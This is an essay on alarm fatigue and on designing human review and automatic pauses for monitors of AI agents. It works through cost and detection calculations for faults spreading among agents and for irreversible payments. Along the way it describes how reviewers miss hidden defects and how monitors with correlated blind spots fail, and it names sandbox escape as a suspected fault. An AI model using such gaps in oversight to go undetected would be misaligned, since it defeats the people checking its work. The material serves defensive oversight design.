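Automatic alarms relieve people of constant watching, but staff who get too many respond less well, a problem called alarm fatigue. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per day, or about one every 90 seconds. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses silenced, ignored, switched off or responded late to 61.1% of alarms. After they received a manual on handling alarms, the figure was still 53.1%.

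*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mostly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. Some staff disabled alarms because they couldn't sustain the workload. Alarms about AI systems differ from hospital alarms in many ways, so these figures don't carry over, but the review shows that trained people ignore alarms even when lives may be at risk.

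Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish between two possible causes of alert fatigue, overload from too much work and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Adding reviewers would help with overload, and combining repeated alerts into one would help with desensitisation.

Attentive reviewers can also reach the wrong conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. The reviewers tested the work and looked over the results, but didn't gather the evidence needed to find defects that caused no visible error. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the number of defects they found varied considerably. A procedure should therefore specify what evidence is needed to clear an alert. If the suspected fault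 is an escape, for example, "no connection left the sandbox" is a better standard than "the tests passed".

The amount of review needed also depends on the system, and can differ even between systems that are about equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%.

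Operators can test their reviewers as well as their monitors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A drop in review time with no change in the approval rate is also a warning sign. Small tests give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%.

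### A procedure for a fault that doubles every two hours

Suppose a company's agents update customer records, and a faulty instruction starts to spread among them. The number of wrong records doubles every two hours. After ten hours, or five doublings, there are 32 times as many wrong records as at the start, and the errors have reached so many other systems that the company can't repair them.

A program checks the agents every two hours. It catches a fault at 71% of the checks where one is present and raises a false alarm at 5% of the others. Both figures come from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, where 5% was the limit set on false alarms. They describe whole runs, so applying them to single checks is an assumption.

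Whenever the fault starts, three checks take place in the next six hours. If each has an independent chance of catching it, all three miss it only 0.29³ = 2.4% of the time. The company can then divide the ten hours like this:

| Stage | Time allowed | Size of the fault at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection, with up to three checks | 6 h | 8 times the original |
| Review | 0.5 h | 9.5 times |
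| Carrying out the pause | 0.5 h | 11.3 times |
| Safety margin | 3 h | 32 times |

The margin allows for an error in either the estimated growth rate or the estimated starting size. The plan would still just work if the fault doubled every 1.4 hours, or if it started at 2.8 times the expected size, but not if both happened. The company should rehearse the pause, because a step expected to take half an hour could take five hours if no one has tested it.

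Next, the company needs an alarm threshold. Suppose a pause costs $2,000 in lost work and irreparable damage to records would cost $60,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the damage is above 2,000/60,000, or about 3.3%.

If two faults start every 100 days, the 1,200 checks in that time produce about 60 false alarms and two true ones. Only about 3.1% of alarms are real, so pausing at once on every alarm would cost slightly more than it saved. If reviewers can clear 80% of the false alarms within half an hour and never clear a real one, 12 false alarms remain. About 14% of the remaining alarms are then real, which easily justifies a pause. If a pause cost $10,000, 17% of alarms would have to be real to justify it, and the company would need a stricter alarm or better reviewers.

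The first response can be milder than a pause. As soon as the alarm sounds, software puts the agents' changes and messages in a queue while the agents keep working. If nobody clears the alarm within 30 minutes, the software pauses the agents. If the alarm is cleared as false before then, the company releases the queue and has lost at most half an hour. Restoring the records from a backup would discard good work along with bad, so the company does that only after a diagnosis.

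The automatic pause matters most at night. Without it, if the alarm came five hours after the fault began and nobody read it for another six, the agents would run for eleven hours and the company would act an hour too late.

The workload may still be too high if the company runs many such systems. Fifty systems would produce 31 alarms a day, and one team would need 15.5 hours to review them. About 65% of alarms would arrive while the team was busy, and many would lead to a pause because nobody had looked at them. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower layer of oversight for such problems, in which developers look at results across many tasks and recalibrate or redesign the system.

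### If half of the faults disappear without help

Suppose half of the faults disappear within two hours without lasting harm. The company could then wait for alarms at two checks in a row before calling the reviewers. This would avoid reacting to faults that have already gone, and reduce false alarms per 100 days from 60 to about three. But the program would catch only 65% of lasting faults in time, compared with 98% if the company called the reviewers after one alarm.

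The table shows the net saving over 100 days, leaving out the cost of the checks, the queue and the reviewers' time:

| Rule | Every fault lasts | Half disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause at once on every alarm | −$7,000 | −$65,000 |
| Pause unless reviewers clear the alarm in 30 minutes | $89,000 | $31,000 |
| The same, but only after two alarms in a row | $74,000 | $37,000 |

If every fault lasts, the company should act on the first alarm. If half disappear, waiting for the second alarm saves more on average, unless the loss is above about $76,000. The company could also hold the changes in the queue for two hours, which gives the agents time to correct themselves while nothing new leaves the system.

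These figures depend on the second check being independent of the first. If the program always misses the same 29% of faults, three checks catch no more than one. Waiting for a second alarm then misses no additional faults, so it is the better rule in both columns, but only because repeated checks can't detect the remaining 29% under either rule.

### If the first harmful action is irreversible

Now suppose the fault is a payment to a fraudster, which the company can't recover. There are no ten hours to divide, and an agent that notices its mistake one step later is already too late, so the program has to check each payment before it goes out. If it flags one and nobody answers, the payment stays unsent.

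Suppose one payment in 5,000 is fraudulent and would lose $60,000. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the program catches 71% of fraudulent payments and holds back about 250 sound payments for each fraud attempted. If the reviewer judges the held payments correctly, the checks prevent an average loss of $42,600 per attempted fraud, so they are worthwhile if each needless delay costs less than about $170.

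If a person had to approve all 5,000 payments, they would receive about 20 times as many requests, and their attention would decline with repetition. The program would still let 29% of the fraudulent payments through. Limiting the size of each payment would reduce the loss from those, even if nobody noticed the fraud.
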